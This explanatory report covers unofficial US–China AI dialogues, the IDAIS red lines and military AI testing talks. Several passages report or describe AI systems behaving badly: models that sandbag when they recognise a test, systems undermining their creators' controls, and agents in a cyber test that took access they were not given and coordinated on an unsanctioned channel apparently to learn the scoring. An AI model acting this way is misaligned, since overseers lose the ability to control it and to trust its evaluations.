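# Unofficial US–China dialogues on AI risk: the International Dialogues on AI Safety and other channels

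## What are the unofficial US–China channels on AI, and how are they meant to work?

Unofficial US–China dialogues on AI are meetings outside formal diplomacy at which scientists, former officials, policy scholars and company staff from the two countries discuss the risks of AI. The first began in the late 2010s. Participants talk about criminals or terrorists using AI to break into computer systems or design biological weapons, developers losing control of very capable systems, and armed forces' use of AI. Nothing they agree binds either government, but these dialogues have often been the only US–China talks on the subject. According to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the governments held a single round of talks in May 2024, followed by a two-year freeze that ended when the two presidents agreed in May 2026 to start again. Xinhua's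 *Urgent* (2026) gave November as the date of the next round.

### Track I, Track 1.5 and Track II

Diplomats sort such contacts by how official they are. Track I means official talks between governments. Track II means unofficial talks between private citizens, often former officials or scientists, who may brief their governments. Track 1.5 means unofficial talks that some serving officials join, usually in a private capacity.

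Track 1.5 dialogues formally differ from Track II in including a serving official, but the two are hard to tell apart in practice. Founders Pledge, a non-profit that advises entrepreneurs on their giving and has funded several US–China dialogues, sees little use for the term Track 1.5, because Chinese participants attend only with the Communist Party's permission and people on both sides expect one another to brief officials afterward. One former American official who took part in a dialogue on AI and biological risks assumed that somebody at every meeting had the job of collecting information on the Americans. The official considered this useful because a report sent through Chinese intelligence would get the American message to Beijing faster.

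Chinese descriptions of Track 1.5 also blur its distinction from Track II. Feng (2026), in *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing*, quotes Wang Yiwei, a professor at Renmin University, describing its purpose as letting participants explore sensitive issues and then pass assessments and workable proposals to decision-makers. Most serious Track II meetings would fit that description. Knowing which officials heard about a meeting beforehand, and which heard about it afterwards, is more useful than knowing its label. American organisers also have a legal reason to keep Washington informed, because the Logan Act of 1799 makes it a crime for private citizens to conduct certain unauthorised negotiations with foreign governments.

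### The main channels

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which the non-profit Safe AI Forum organises, have brought together senior Chinese and Western scientists since October 2023. At their 2024 meeting in Beijing, the participants agreed on a list of red lines, meaning things that no AI system should be able or allowed to do.

AI companies had a more private channel. In July and October 2023 the Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, arranged two meetings in Geneva that stayed secret until the *Financial Times* reported them the following January. Scientists and policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere met representatives of Tsinghua University and other Chinese state institutions. They discussed the risks of the technology and how to encourage spending on safety research, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret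 summit between US and Chinese companies*, which draws on the *Financial Times* story. Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging with Chinese* (2024) reports that ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu took no part, and that Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not attend. The Western side therefore included firms that were building the most capable models of the day, but the Chinese participants could not speak for their country's largest technology companies.

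An unnamed negotiator who attended the Geneva meetings told the *Financial Times* that the organisers had briefed White House, British and Chinese officials beforehand. Il Sole 24 Ore's retelling mentions only the briefing, while Firstpost's says the meetings "received support" from all three governments. Both versions rest on one anonymous witness, so the weaker claim, that officials were briefed, is safer to believe. China's embassy in London gave a general statement in favour of discussing AI governance. The three companies and Tsinghua declined to comment.

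Think tanks run most of the other channels. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, in Washington, has a China AI Initiative whose co-director, Scott Singer, convenes Track II dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts. Carnegie's proposals for such talks are fairly technical. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, would start with how to test models for extreme risks, including how to organise "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the fault. He argues that neither side should explain the prompts it uses to draw sensitive data out of a model, or share specialised biological knowledge that could make a model more dangerous. At an event covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), his co-director Matt Sheehan added the problem of testing systems that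 behave differently once they recognise a test. These are the convenors' published wishes, which are weaker evidence than a record of what the Chinese side has been willing to discuss.

The National Committee on US–China Relations, an American non-profit, comes at AI from commerce. With the China-U.S. Green Fund it holds a yearly Track II dialogue on the digital economy, whose eighth round took place in Beijing on 28–31 October 2025. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former US director of national intelligence, led the Americans. Xu Lin, the Green Fund's chairman, led a Chinese group heavy with professors and industry-association officials. They put their conclusions in writing, in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), and several of them go further than one would expect from a meeting about semiconductors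 and 6G:

- The two countries should agree that neither will launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure.
- They should jointly promote red lines for AI safety, at the United Nations and elsewhere, and invite countries such as Britain, Canada and Singapore into discussions of extreme risks.
- They should open official talks on AI safety and security, with a focus on methods of testing that work in both countries.
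- They should set up a high-level dialogue on "loss of control", made up of leading laboratories and safety experts and shielded from the ups and downs of the wider relationship.

The delegates also noted a language problem that affects every channel here. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and it does not correspond exactly to what Americans mean by "AI security", which centres on weapons of mass destruction, cyber operations and loss of control. Two delegations can therefore sign the same sentence but understand it differently. This may be why the delegates thought compatible testing methods were a more realistic near-term goal than uniform standards.

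There are two reasons not to read too much into the agreement. No American delegate worked for a company that builds frontier models, so the delegates were recommending a dialogue among leading laboratories to people who were not there. The safety items were also packaged with commercial requests for easier licensing of chips without military uses, fewer visa refusals, and Chinese batteries for American data centres. The delegates called Track II "often … the only functioning venue" for serious exchange on these subjects. They were judging their own forum, but the state of official AI talks in late 2025 supports their claim.

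The most official channel is also the least concerned with AI. On 25 August 2026 the Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society, an American non-profit, held the third China–US Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing, with about 40 people present. They had started the series in 2023 and held the second round in June 2024. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026) lists AI fifth among six areas for cooperation, between healthcare and food security. It describes the participants as staff of Chinese government departments and American "strategic and business community figures", so the meeting looks like Track 1.5 for China and closer to Track II for the United States. The dialogue does offer access to senior party officials. Liu Haixing, who heads the International Department, gave the keynote speech. The day before, Feng reports, the senior party leader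 Wang Huning received the American delegates, who raised the need to guard against risks from AI.

The Track II dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University has always focused on AI and national security. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), one participant looks back on seven years of the dialogue. Other dialogues include one on military AI run by the organisation INHR. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology, says in NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that she joined several in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026 alone.

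### Concordia AI

Foreigners looking for Chinese counterparts on AI safety often meet Concordia AI first. It calls itself a social enterprise (a business with a public purpose) and has offices in Beijing and Singapore. Its founder and chief executive, Brian Tse, was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before turning to AI, according to SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025), a speaker biography from a Singapore conference.

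Much of Concordia AI's work is helping each side understand the other. It writes a newsletter for English readers and a report called *State of AI Safety in China*, whose 2026 edition came out on 14 July. It also tests models. According to the newsletter's archive, *AI Safety in China*, it reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, and in August that several models had crossed a key risk threshold. With Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, it has written a framework for managing the risks of frontier models. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) describes the framework as requiring tests for extreme-risk capabilities before release, though developers are not legally required to follow it.

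As a go-between, Concordia AI brings Chinese and American participants to its events. It reported that the programme of a forum it ran in 2023 included Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, and representatives of Anthropic, xAI and a Washington think tank. One of its managers, Kwan Yee Ng, handles its dealings with the United Nations, the international AI summits and Track II dialogues, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*. Tse spoke to ministers at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. According to the transcript Concordia AI published, he recommended the Beijing red lines to them and said that at least one major government-affiliated think tank and two major government-funded laboratories in China were already testing models for threats such as cyberattacks.

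Concordia AI has visible but informal ties to the Chinese state. GovAI's *Brian Tse* lists Tse as an adviser to the World AI Conference, an expert on the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance, and an AI expert for the think tank of the China Association for Science and Technology. The World AI Conference, where Concordia AI hosts its own safety forum, has strong political backing; Premier Li Qiang opened it in 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. These ties don't make Concordia AI an arm of government, and a go-between needs standing in Beijing to be useful. Neither Tse's biographies nor his remarks in Seoul name a funder. This omission matters because Western money can make a Chinese project look like a foreign influence operation in China, and Chinese state money can make it look like one in the West.

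### How talk could change policy

Private citizens cannot sign treaties, so they can only have an effect through someone who can. Founders Pledge, a funder explaining its own grants, has described the possible routes in more detail than most. It based its account on interviews and Cold War history, and acknowledges that it has only partly validated the model.

The first route is information. An expert hears something at a meeting and briefs officials at home. Analysts check it against satellite images, trade data or reports from other dialogues. If the evidence supports it, the government changes its estimate of its rival and, with luck, its policy. The danger is what political scientists call the security dilemma, in which each state arms because it misreads the other's precautions as preparations for attack. After the United States renounced biological weapons under President Nixon, Soviet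 officials took the continuing defensive research at Fort Detrick as a sign of a hidden offensive programme, and expanded their own. AI is prone to the same problem because satellites cannot photograph software.

The whole chain may have worked in the summer of 2020, when parts of the Chinese military apparently believed that the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea. A former American policymaker who was at the Defense Department at the time told Founders Pledge that Chinese officials had signaled alarm through Track II and Track 1.5 meetings. Word reached the department's leaders, who used the official telephone link to say that no attack was coming. General Mark Milley's reassuring call is public knowledge, but the account of the unofficial meetings' role comes from this one interview.

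Participants can also use these channels to spread falsehoods, for example by exaggerating what a weapon or AI model can do. One interviewee described some dialogues as "stacked with collectors" from Chinese intelligence. Founders Pledge argues that honesty is not strictly necessary. Organisers can still learn from who attends, who defers to whom, and whether people treat a safety-minded scientist with respect or ignore her, and they can debrief participants afterwards about what to disbelieve.

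A second route is to solve a technical problem that diplomats have neither the time nor the training for. Founders Pledge calls this a "diplomatic subsidy". The standard example is the Pugwash Conferences, which from 1957 brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Washington and Moscow were trying to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests but could not agree on how to detect violations, because an underground explosion shakes the earth much as an earthquake does. The Americans proposed on-site inspections, and Soviet participants reacted badly. Scientists at Pugwash suggested using sealed seismic detectors, or "black boxes", which would record tremors without an inspector present. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, and Glenn Seaborg, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, both credited Pugwash with a breakthrough.

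The governments never used the boxes. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, so the problem the boxes would have solved fell outside the treaty. On Founders Pledge's reading, the proposal still helped to move stalled negotiations forward.

The example applies best to AI disputes about measurement. Two countries could in principle compare how they test a model's ability to help make a pathogen without giving each other access to their models, which is roughly what Singer and the National Committee's delegates have in mind. The example applies poorly to the dispute over chips, because measurement can't resolve a disagreement when one side comes to a safety meeting mainly to get export controls lifted, as Singer writes the Chinese team did in 2024.

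Dialogues may also work by preparing people who later advise the government or join it. Few people in Washington have spent years talking with Chinese AI researchers. Founders Pledge draws on a history of Pugwash by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who found that the two sides' scientists sometimes had complementary strengths, with the Americans knowing more about the risks and their Soviet colleagues having better access to power. He also found that the centralised Soviet system could help an idea advance, because a general secretary who liked it could override the military. Founders Pledge acknowledges that it is unclear whether Xi Jinping's China works this way. It is similarly cautious about the story that Pugwash contacts gave Henry Kissinger the idea for the opening to China in the early 1970s, and thinks he might well have reached it through his reading of European history.

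These channels work most directly by preparing official talks. A government that wants to test an idea without the embarrassment of a refusal can have a private participant raise it. Sarah Beran, the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council in 2022, told NPR that the US side did this after Beijing cut off military-to-military talks over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. It used Track II dialogues to suggest possible levels and topics for resumed contact, then used the results in formal negotiations. Biden and Xi agreed to restore the talks in 2023. Beran's account is better evidence than most of what organisers offer because she used the channel as an official, but in this case Washington already knew what it wanted.

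Attempts to measure the effect more broadly have made little progress. Founders Pledge cites research by Tobias Böhmelt, who found that official mediation in conflicts was about 1.2 times as effective when unofficial efforts accompanied it. But it advises against relying on the figure, since unofficial talks may be more common in conflicts that were easier to settle. Its own case for funding talks is closer to a bet that a session costing $100,000 to $300,000, little compared with what governments spend on defence, could shift the priorities of two governments at once.

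## What did the scientists agree at the International Dialogues on AI Safety?

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin founded IDAIS. Bengio, at the Université de Montréal, and Yao, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. Zhang is a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu and the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five meetings as of June 2026, held at Ditchley Park near Oxford and then in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. Participants issued a joint statement at each.

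Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped develop the first meeting and later co-founded the Safe AI Forum, which runs the series. The forum began as a project of FAR.AI, an American non-profit research group. FAR.AI announced the forum's independence in May 2025 in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), but another FAR.AI page, *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, dates the split to the second half of 2024. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, sits on the forum's board in a personal capacity.

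American philanthropy pays for at least part of the work. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records two grants for the dialogues, $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. The forum has also worked with Chinese institutions. The Beijing Academy of AI was its partner for the Beijing meeting, and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory were its partners in Shanghai.

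The scientists write their statements within days. In Beijing and Venice, they turned the first day's discussion into a text and presented it to officials or other policymakers on the second day. In London, they drafted and signed within three days. Attendees don't have to sign. Tsinghua AIR, Zhang's institute, reports that more than 20 scientists and governance experts came to Ditchley Park and that only some of them signed. People can also sign without travelling. Geoffrey Hinton, who has won both the Turing Award and a Nobel Prize, joined the Venice signatories remotely, according to a *New York Times* article that Portside reposted. So "consensus" here means agreement among people who accepted an invitation to discuss extreme risks, and it doesn't measure the views of AI researchers in either country as a whole.

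### The Beijing red lines

The scientists met at Ditchley Park on 18–20 October 2023 and published a statement on 31 October, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. They asked governments to define red lines for AI and to require the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, along with all its copies, but they did not name any lines themselves (IDAIS, 2023). Most of their other requests were meant to help governments see how AI was being developed. They wanted developers to register powerful models, including open-source copies, and submit to independent security and safety audits, and they wanted governments to monitor large data centres.

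The scientists agreed on the list at the second meeting, in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* counts 24 signatories. All four founders signed, as did Hinton and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. Two Chinese AI developers were represented, Zhipu AI by its chief executive, Zhang Peng, and ByteDance by its head of research, Li Hang. Nobody from an American company that builds frontier models signed the list, though Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the next two statements.

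In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they proposed five lines, as a first list that later meetings would extend:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: a system must not be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. The line covers exact copies and also new systems of similar or greater ability.
- Power seeking: a system must not act to "unduly increase" how much power or influence it has.
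- Assisting weapon development: no system should "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions against biological and chemical weapons.
- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, autonomously, cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
- Deception: no system should be able to "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or capability of crossing any of the other four lines.

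The deception line doesn't cover every lie a chatbot might tell. The signatories were worried about a model that hides a dangerous ability, because regulators would enforce the other four lines mostly by testing. For example, a regulator might test whether a model can help to design a pathogen by setting it relevant tasks and scoring the answers. If the model recognises the test and answers badly on purpose, the regulator gets a falsely reassuring result, even if the developer is honest. A model that can do this would make the test evidence on weapons, cyberattacks, replication and power seeking worthless.

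The signatories also set out how governments might enforce the lines. Each country would immediately start to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, so that its government could see the most advanced systems and stop dangerous ones from spreading. National regulators would adopt matching requirements. International auditors would then assess each country's rules, and only countries that passed would have access to global markets. This is the most forceful idea in the plan and the hardest to picture in practice, because the United States and China would have to let outsiders judge their laws and accept exclusion if they failed. The signatories did not say who the auditors would be.

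Developers, rather than regulators, would carry the burden of proof. They would have to show convincingly, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that a model would not cross a line. The signatories also called on developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, a figure carried over from Ditchley Park. They left out the Ditchley demand for immediate shutdown, so the Beijing text deals more with keeping systems behind the lines than with what to do once one has crossed.

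### What the later meetings changed

The scientists took up that missing part in Venice in September 2024. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who signed the first four statements, asked the *New York Times* "who are you going to call?" if somebody detects a model starting to improve itself. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed that each state create an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents. An international body would bring these authorities together to agree on reporting, tripwires and a contingency plan.

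They also proposed precautions that would apply before a model reached a red line. Developers would watch for "early-warning thresholds", levels of capability at which a model might be coming close to a line. Limited testing would be enough below a threshold, but above it the developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the design was safe. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before training continued. The scientists admitted that testing alone gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model, a useful correction to the Beijing text. They were vaguer about money, replacing the one-third target with global research funds that would grow to a "significant fraction" of AI research spending.

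Those funds would pay partly for verification, the part of the Venice statement most relevant to US–China relations. A state that promises to keep its developers from crossing a red line needs a way to prove it has done so without handing over their models. The scientists suggested independent audits, software that records what a developer did, and mechanisms built into AI chips. They presented these as methods for researchers to develop, and asked for international teams to try to break them.

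The Shanghai meeting, on 22–25 July 2025, focused on deception. Concordia AI pointed out that the earlier statements had placed most of the risks in the future, but this time the signatories wrote that some systems already showed the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They asked for safety testing and monitoring before and after release, research on systems that are safe by design, and red lines that an international body could help to verify. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* describes the Shanghai red lines as actions that AI must never take. This is a change from Beijing, where three of the five red lines ruled out abilities, whether or not a system used them.

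The London meeting, held at the Royal Society on 17–19 April 2026, shifted the focus from AI systems acting on their own to people misusing them. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) carries the statement in English and Chinese. The statement's signatories predicted that non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and wrote that some damage was now likely. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility for coordination.

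The scientists mainly proposed that governments and developers agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. They wanted a legal compact to support this agreement because they no longer thought voluntary promises were enough. They were especially concerned about open-weight models, which anyone can download and which cannot be recalled after release. They proposed that developers of the models most capable of hacking check users' identities and give trusted defenders early access, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. For biology, the scientists asked governments to require companies that synthesise DNA and other nucleic acids to screen what they make, and asked developers of open-weight models to filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

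Some of this was already happening. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 7 April, ten days before the meeting, Anthropic restricted public access to its Claude Mythos Preview model because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws.

The English and Chinese versions of the London statement differ slightly. In English, the scientists warn that "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, while the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. That looks like a mistake, but a difference in the footnotes could matter more. The English footnote defines non-state actors as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI. The Chinese one defines them as actors without a government's authorisation.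 A private contractor who hacks on a government's behalf could fit the English definition but not the Chinese one, and two governments would argue about such contractors if they tried to turn the statement into a commitment.

### Have AI systems crossed the lines?

What the scientists agreed in Beijing depends on a few words that they left undefined. "Able to" is the easiest to test, since evaluators can give a system the task and see whether it succeeds. They must first decide whether to switch off the developer's safeguards, because a model may refuse with them on and succeed with them off. "Substantially" can be measured by comparing people who have the model with people who have only the internet, but the signatories did not say how big a difference counts. "Unduly" can't be measured until somebody decides how much power an AI system ought to have.

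Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have made some progress towards making such terms testable. Their 2025 risk framework sets red lines and early-warning indicators for hacking, biological and chemical risks, self-replication, uncontrolled AI research and strategic deception. These risks overlap heavily with the Beijing list. A companion report tested 18 models against the red lines and indicators.

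AI systems have crossed the cyberattack line as the scientists wrote it. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both OpenAI models took over a hardened simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The newer model did it at a median cost of $168. The conditions favoured the models because the institute had turned safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

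In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A report by the evaluator METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 700 agents joined the attack. Hugging Face's losses may not count as "serious", but the red line forbids the ability to cause serious losses, whether or not any occur. Agents that can break into a real company, and models that can take over a hardened network, have that ability.

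The Beijing red line on hacking was probably never workable. The skill that lets a model break into a network also lets it find security flaws for the owner to fix, so banning it would take it away from defenders too. The London signatories seem to have accepted this. They did not use the term "red line", and their thresholds for hacking ability trigger tests and delays, whereas the Beijing line would have banned the system outright.

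Public evidence suggests that no AI system has crossed the self-improvement half of the first line, though AI now does much of the work of improving AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The line permits AI to help in this way because people still approve and assist, but it offers little protection if human approval becomes a formality.

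The copying half looks weaker. For an open-weight model, copying itself means moving files that anyone can download, and an agent that can take over a company's network has most of the skills needed to find somewhere to put them. This is an inference from the hacking results, which are weaker evidence than a system that copied itself and kept running would be.

The scientists' later statement in London raises doubt about whether their red line on weapons still holds. They wrote that controlled studies show "substantial virology uplift" from frontier models, compared with internet access alone, when people draw up laboratory protocols. The red line, written two years earlier, used the word "substantially". It may still hold, because a virology protocol is not a weapon design and the scientists described AI as helping non-experts with only some steps in the laboratory, but they never said whether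 it did. The clause about the weapons conventions adds little, since those treaties bind states and an AI system cannot be a party to one.

Some recorded conduct by AI agents could be called power seeking, but there is no way to settle whether it is. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) cites an August report in which the UK institute counted 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests. The agents in the Hugging Face attack took access that nobody had given them, and talked to one another on an unsanctioned message board when they were supposed to be isolated. METR thought their main motive was to learn how the test was scored. Most people would call it "undue" to seize access in order to do better in a test, but the statement doesn't define the word.

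The red line on deception has probably not been crossed, because it covers only systems that "consistently" deceive. The Shanghai signatories gave examples of models undermining their creators' controls, but the creators or other researchers had caught those models. It is harder to be sure about models that deceive well, because developers who were misled every time would report that the model had passed their tests.

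### The objection that the statements bind nobody

No government has signed an IDAIS statement, and no company has promised anything in one. Zhang Peng, who ran Zhipu AI, was among the signatories who called on AI developers to spend a third of their research budgets on safety, but his signature did not commit the company to spending anything.

The signatories address their statements mainly to governments. At Ditchley Park they hoped to inform talks between states. In Venice they argued that trusted methods of verification had allowed rival states to make specific agreements before and could do so again. In London they called for a legal compact because they could not create one themselves. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) similarly supports the format, arguing that scientists can make the subject less political and build a shared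 understanding of the science. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, goes further and credits statements like those from Ditchley Park and Beijing with informing later official negotiations.

A scientific report doesn't need the force of law, but if it is meant to give governments something to adopt, its wording has to be good enough to adopt. A diplomat who wanted to use the Beijing red lines would first have to define "unduly" and "substantially", then explain why the cyberattack line should stay on the list. The London proposals are closer to usable because they set out what governments and developers should do before a release, but they leave the hardest part, the thresholds, for governments and companies to negotiate.

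## Do these channels bear on limits to military AI?

Unofficial talks on AI can produce safety rules, which apply to AI systems whoever owns them, or military limits, which a state accepts on its own forces. A government can impose safety rules on companies without changing what its army does, but it has to give something up to accept a military limit. The scientists at IDAIS agreed mostly on safety rules, though some of these would bind armies if governments took the wording literally.

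### The IDAIS statements, applied to an army

The Beijing red lines make no exception for armed forces. The line on cyberattacks would restrict the US and Chinese militaries most, because it rules out any AI system that can carry out a seriously damaging attack autonomously. A military cyber unit that built an agent to shut down an enemy's power grid would cross the line as soon as the agent worked, even if nobody used it. The same agent might cross the line on replication if it spread by copying itself, though a commander could argue that the order to launch it counted as human approval.

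The line on weapons of mass destruction would also bind governments. The scientists wrote that no AI system should substantially help "actors" design such weapons, and a state is an actor. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons laboratories, and a laboratory that used AI to design much better warheads would cross that line.

IDAIS's Beijing text doesn't mention autonomous weapons or AI in nuclear command. A drone that finds and kills people without an operator's approval crosses none of the five red lines, provided it doesn't copy itself or mislead its designers. The line on power seeking covers a system that unduly increases its own power, whereas a weapon normally increases the power of the army that owns it. A system with authority to launch nuclear weapons probably wouldn't cross that line either, since its commanders would have given it that authority. The scientists mentioned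 nuclear war only as a precedent, because cooperation between scientists and governments had helped to avert it.

The Beijing statement's red lines probably weren't written with militaries in mind. Its enforcement plan relies on closing global markets to countries with weak rules, which would not deter a defence ministry from building a cyber weapon for its own use. The plan also requires developers to register large training runs with their own government, but that government would itself have ordered any military run. The main duties in the Ditchley Park and Venice statements, such as audits and safety cases, also fall on developers.

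The London statement of April 2026 is explicitly about "malicious, non-state actors". The scientists did not ask states to give up the capabilities they feared such actors would gain. Tsinghua AIR published the English and Chinese footnotes defining the term side by side, and both exclude a uniformed cyber unit. The Chinese definition, unlike the English one, depends on authorisation, so a government could take a hacking group outside it by authorising the group. Other governments would struggle to check this, because states rarely publish such authorisations.

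Two of the London proposals would still affect states. The scientists wanted governments to build mechanisms for disclosing software vulnerabilities, which intelligence agencies sometimes keep secret for their own attacks. They also wanted research on defences against biological attack to be done without advancing offensive capabilities as a by-product. This would restrain how states do defensive research, but the statement contains no similar restraint on cyber operations.

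### The INHR dialogue on military AI

Experts from the two countries have discussed military AI in a separate dialogue, which met in Thailand in May 2024, around the time the governments held their first official AI talks in Geneva. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* draws on interviews with two American participants. One was Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. The other was a former senior official who spoke anonymously.

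DefenseScoop did not name the organisers. Founders Pledge lists a grant of €115,000 for a session on AI and biological risks organised by INHR and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, and quotes the anonymous official's interview in connection with those talks. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) confirms the Thailand meeting, the Founders Pledge funding and the dialogue's focus on the safety of military AI. It names the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, as co-host but doesn't mention the Chinese association, so the evidence for the association's role is Founders Pledge's account.

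INHR describes the participants as retired generals, diplomats, technical experts and businesspeople from 13 countries, including Russia and India. Some of the Chinese participants have military backgrounds. INHR's *Influence of AI technology and governance developments on the LAWS GGE* (2025), a notice for a side event at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, lists a retired associate professor from China's National Defense University among the dialogue's past participants. The notice also dates the dialogue to 2018.

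When Shanahan joined in about 2020, the group was trying to agree on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. The Chinese participants understood the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" differently, and Shanahan said the two sides talked past each other until both put their definitions in writing. Even then, the American term "system" might become "platform" when translated into Chinese and back. Without a shared definition, two armies could promise not to use autonomous weapons and each keep using those it called something else.

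### The pilot and the algorithm

According to the former official, the Chinese participants preferred to begin with broad principles. The Americans responded with case studies and tabletop exercises, in which participants play out an imaginary crisis. In one exercise, a faulty algorithm causes a fictional country's weapon to hit another country's aircraft and kill the pilot, though nobody intended the attack.

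Suppose the weapon belonged to Green-Land. Its government says the death was an accident, but it would say the same if it had fired on purpose. It could open the weapon's software to foreign inspectors and reveal military secrets, or refuse and look guilty. Blue-Land has to decide whether to retaliate, and in a tense relationship it will probably assume the worst. A shared principle that humans should control weapons wouldn't help, because both countries could have signed it before the accident and still disagree about what happened.

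Any measure that might help has to be in place before the weapon fires. If Green-Land had already explained how it tests such weapons and what errors it expects, Blue-Land could compare the accident with that explanation. The former official thought this lesson was "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", though no Chinese participant confirms this in the article.

The group then worked on test-and-evaluation guidelines, including standards for investigating accidents. Neither country would let the other's government lead an investigation into its military. The participants therefore looked for a procedure that could reassure the other country that investigators would find the cause of an accident and that the weapon would stay out of use until the problem was fixed. Such assurances are hard to make convincing when a government is investigating itself.

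Testing guidelines also require some idea of how often a weapon may fail. When the group discussed acceptable error rates, a Chinese official suggested a system might need to be 75 per cent safe. The Americans objected to a one-in-four risk of an accident, and he asked whether the loss would be "one dead American". The former official thought the Chinese official might have been joking.

### What the participants published

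The group finished its guidelines in December 2024, after almost two years of work. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises 22 practices. These include testing AI under conditions close to those of real use, checking again for hazards before moving a system to a different environment, planning for catastrophic errors, especially in strategic command and control, and publishing parts of militaries' testing methods.

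*AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* has a longer version of the 22 practices, with more on accidents. Governments would need to decide which incidents call for an investigation, whether it should take place within or beyond national jurisdiction, what happens to classified information, and how much to disclose. These are the right questions for the case of the dead pilot, but the experts left governments to answer them.

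None of the practices bans a weapon. In the longer text, the experts do advise militaries to keep human commanders and operators responsible for targeting decisions, and to keep errors by generative AI in weapon control within "negligible limits". An army that followed this advice would have to keep an unreliable system out of service, which would limit military AI in practice. But the experts didn't define "negligible", and they asked governments only to consider which practices might become binding.

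The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue has published a draft code of conduct, though it may not be the one Shanahan worked on. *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems* says that the draft came out of two years of consultation among Chinese, American and other experts, but doesn't mention INHR. The centre's experts sought "principles and limitations" on weapons with significant AI components. CNAS describes its own project in almost the same words, except that it sought "principles and practices" for testing them. If the code and the guidelines come from one continuous effort, its members lowered their aim from limiting weapons to testing them.

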